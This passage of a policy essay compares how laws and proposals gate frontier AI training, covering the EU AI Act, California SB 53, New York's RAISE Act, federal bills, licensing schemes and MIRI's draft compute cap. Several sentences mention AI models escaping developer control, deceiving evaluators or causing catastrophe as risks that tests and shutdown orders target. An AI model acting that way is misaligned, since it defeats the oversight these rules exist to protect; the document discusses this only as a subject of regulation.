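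These duties apply to models that developers offer in the EU. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from training one in Texas.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and leaves officials much less to decide. The statutory text, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 total. It also covers developers that have only started a run but intend to pass the threshold. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish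 and follow a safety framework. The law doesn't require notice of a particular run, and no official approves anything. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act closely follows California's law but gives officials more discretion, so the two laws could work quite differently in practice. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that an office in the department will also be able to accept federal standards in place of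 the state's own rules on reporting incidents.

| Law | Threshold | Notice of a planned run | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order (revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Yes | Receive reports |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, with exceptions both ways | Yes | Demand information, impose fines, keep a model off the market |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | Sue for penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Make rules, sue for penalties |

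### What lobbying changed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone much further than SB 53. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 would also have created a state division to oversee developers, who would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

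Meta, Google, OpenAI and many investors opposed the bill, and legislators amended it several times. They limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and protected companies that adapt someone else's model unless those companies spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. In July 2024 the AI company Anthropic asked for further changes. The legislature then dropped the new division and the perjury clause, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most of the other opponents did not change their minds.

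Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes fewer duties on developers, mostly disclosure.

SB 53 also changed on its way through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version that would have required outside audits from 2030. The final law dropped that requirement, which weakened the bill, but it also broadened the definition of a catastrophe. The earlier version defined one as harm to more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the first figure to 50 people.

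The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, which would have included some small models that a compute threshold alone would miss. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Later amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

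They also changed the test for a large developer from one based on compute to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This is a weakness because a well-funded startup can train a very large model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a threshold to fit its purpose, and a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are.

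Lobbying in Europe was about whether the rules would be binding. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow voluntary codes instead, and the French AI company Mistral supported them in this. The final law has binding duties, and the heaviest apply above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, a threshold that no European developer was then known to have crossed. The choice of threshold may have been a concession, but it was also a natural place to separate GPT-4 from nearly every other model.

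Developers who dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill as targets. Developers would then have one set of federal officials to persuade instead of several states.

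The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an under secretary at the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 compute threshold, but not lower it, after considering factors that include advances in algorithms. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a threshold, so the under secretary could conclude that this one was too high but have no power to lower it.

### Proposals to require permission

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above some level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of them at AI companies, proposed a fuller scheme of safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to make developers comply. Their strongest option for compliance was licensing. A regulator could require a license before release, or even before training,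 and base its decision on risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and they did not settle what would happen if the regulator missed a deadline. One co-author, Sara Hooker, later criticized compute thresholds.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a reporting duty could grow into a license. At first, developers would notify the government of a planned run. Later they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. It would cover the model's expected abilities, security and plans for testing. Eventually a run could not start until a regulator approved it, so a developer that received no answer presumably could not proceed. The regulator would also have to approve the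 model's release after independent tests. Belfield would enforce this partly by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

Other researchers doubt that regulators know enough to run such a system. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad safety principles and close supervision, and writing more specific rules as regulators learn. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that a system like US drug approval would fit AI poorly in several ways. For example, it is hard to say exactly what the "product" is when developers keep modifying a model.

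Congress has considered weaker permission requirements. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The Commerce Department would have designed a test of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks, and the developer would have run it and submitted the results. An under secretary could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited the model's release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in prison.

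The bill barred only models that the under secretary had prohibited. If nobody opened a review, the developer could apparently go ahead. The text didn't clearly require developers to wait during a review either, though Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. The office could not require tests for any other kind of risk, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

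The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they joined a testing program at the Energy Department and handed over whatever the department requested, including the weights. The tests would cover loss of control, deception, and weapons risks. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that had terrible results. The program would mainly gather evidence, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days of the act's passage.

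| Proposal | Who decides | When | Main evidence | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors (2023) | A licensing regulator | Before release, perhaps before training | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | Left open |
| Belfield (2024) | A national regulator | Before training, then before release | Safety case, then independent tests | The run waits |
| Romney bill (2024) | Commerce under secretary | Before release | Developer's results on an official test | The release can go ahead |
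| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Nobody approves or refuses | Before release | Energy Department tests | The release can go ahead if the developer has cooperated |

The last column matters if the agency is short of staff, because an overloaded regulator would stop training altogether under Belfield's scheme and let almost everything through under Romney's.

### Power to stop a particular model

The main 2026 bills would let developers proceed without permission but allow officials to stop them in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, larger developers would have more duties. All developers training with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and yearly audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion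 in spending would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

"Adequate" here means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a very open-ended legal standard. The developer would choose and pay the firm that applies it, an obvious conflict of interest. The bill's safeguards against this include disclosure of the verifiers' funding and a yearly GAO report on their independence.

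A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding again that the danger existed. This default expiry would protect developers from an official who neglected to lift an order, but a dangerous model would become lawful again if the department missed a deadline.

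The same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covered a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies. Congress would probably have to amend at least one of the bills to pass both, because the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds.

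Senators were also negotiating a bill, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which is based on a Reuters report. The bill would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block releases it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators, who included Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should test the models.

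LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Caps on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that accept these limits:

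- **Below 10^22 operations:** developers may train freely.
- **From 10^22 to 10^24:** they may train if they declare the run and accept monitoring.
- **Above 10^24:** no one may train.

Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10^23 operations. These limits are far below current practice. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which took about 7.2 × 10^23, would have needed monitoring. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models.

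To verify compliance, countries would first have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and governments would also rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit on clusters fits the cap on training fairly well. But the same chips could reach 10^22 in about 18 days, so small unmonitored runs would still be possible. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because better methods could make the cap useless.

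In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much looser cap of 10^27 operations on training a model, together with a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running one. The training cap would allow models larger than any known when he wrote.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban a kind of model instead of a quantity of compute. They announced their forthcoming bill on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency writes safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in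 prison, and companies could be dissolved.

This is a flat ban with a vague trigger. A developer could reasonably wonder whether its current model already meets the definition, and a prosecutor might have to rely on disputed tests to prove that it does. A compute cap avoids that problem but would also ban harmless large models. Sanders's earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4214* (2026), has a trigger that is much easier to observe. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards.

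### One run under three gates

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the run would occupy about 97,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost around $420 million. It would pass MIRI's cap after about seven hours, the EU threshold on day 3 and the 10^26 line on day 30.

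| | SB 53 | Approval before training | MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator learns first | The company's general safety framework | The planned run, its expected abilities and its security | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| What it decides | Nothing about this run | Whether to allow it, and on what conditions | Whether the run exceeds 10^24 |
| What it can prevent | Very little before harm occurs | The run or the model's release | The run, if inspectors find it |

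Under SB 53, California would have no right to advance notice of the run. It would learn about the model mainly from the report the company publishes at release and any summaries of internal risks it sends before then. If the company broke its own framework, the state could sue. The threat of a lawsuit and bad publicity may make the company more careful, but no official could order it to stop. If the company also planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission would get notice before the run and could later restrict sales there.

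Under a scheme like Belfield's, the regulator would read the company's safety case before any training. It might approve the run on condition that the company pause on day 30, test the partly trained model and report the results. It could then refuse to let the run continue, which neither California nor the Commission can do. But it would have to make the first decision without a model to test, and if it wrongly approved the run, the company would have a dangerous model on its servers. Romney's bill would have let officials act only at the end, and a full 90-day review could have doubled the time between starting the run and releasing the model.

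MIRI's cap would prohibit the run, which is 300 times over the limit, regardless of the company's reputation, its security or the model's purpose. Inspectors would have little trouble finding 97,000 H100s, a cluster about 6,000 times the size that countries would have to register. The cap would apply to a company abroad only if its government had joined the agreement. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would allow the same run, but at fourfold annual growth a company's runs would grow from 3 × 10^26 to the cap in about ten months.

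### Objections and replies

Many critics think licensing would protect the biggest companies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 reply to Anderljung and his co-authors that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power in a few hands. Altman's support for licensing also made some people suspicious. A high threshold weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A company that can spend $420 million on one run can probably afford a safety case, but an established company is more likely to know the regulators and to have had a run approved before, and a newcomer pays for its chips while it waits for approval.

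The objection is much stronger against a low cap or an old threshold. An article on the legal news site JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, or roughly 57 new models a year. If each took 90 days to review, an agency would have about 14 reviews open at any time, many of them for companies well behind the leaders. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few developers, though raising it would also end oversight of older kinds of model.

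Gates also slow useful research. The largest runs are growing fourfold a year, so a 90-day delay sets a developer back by a factor of about 1.4 in compute. That seems tolerable if the review catches a serious danger even occasionally. A cap is a much greater sacrifice, because it gives up the benefits of every larger model, including any that would help with medicine or AI safety. MIRI accepts that loss because it thinks superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so the argument over the cap is mostly about how likely that is. Readers who put the chance very low will think the treaty gives up far too much, and better verification would not change their minds.

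A regulator that approves runs in advance has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Belfield replies that governments already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments based on predictions. The comparison is only partly convincing, since rocket engineers have decades of failures to learn from, while scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict its abilities. Pausing a run for tests helps because officials can then examine a partly trained model.

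Waiting until release gives officials the best evidence, but a model can be dangerous before then. The Romney and Hawley bills both define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, before any gate applied. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but only once officials saw an imminent catastrophe.

Models trained below the compute threshold are the hardest problem for all three kinds of gate. A government could designate them one by one, as the EU can, or take the approach of the FRONTIER Act, which would extend an emergency order to later models trained substantially on a suspended model's outputs. That would stop the same company from getting around the order by training a small copy. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with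 them, so an unconnected company that had already collected the outputs could still train on them.

A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also bring inspectors into places that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, which many universities and ordinary businesses can afford, so MIRI's limit would cover them too. Even then, the cap would depend on the draft's restrictions on research, and inspectors would find it much harder to check whether a few researchers were working on a better algorithm than to count chips.
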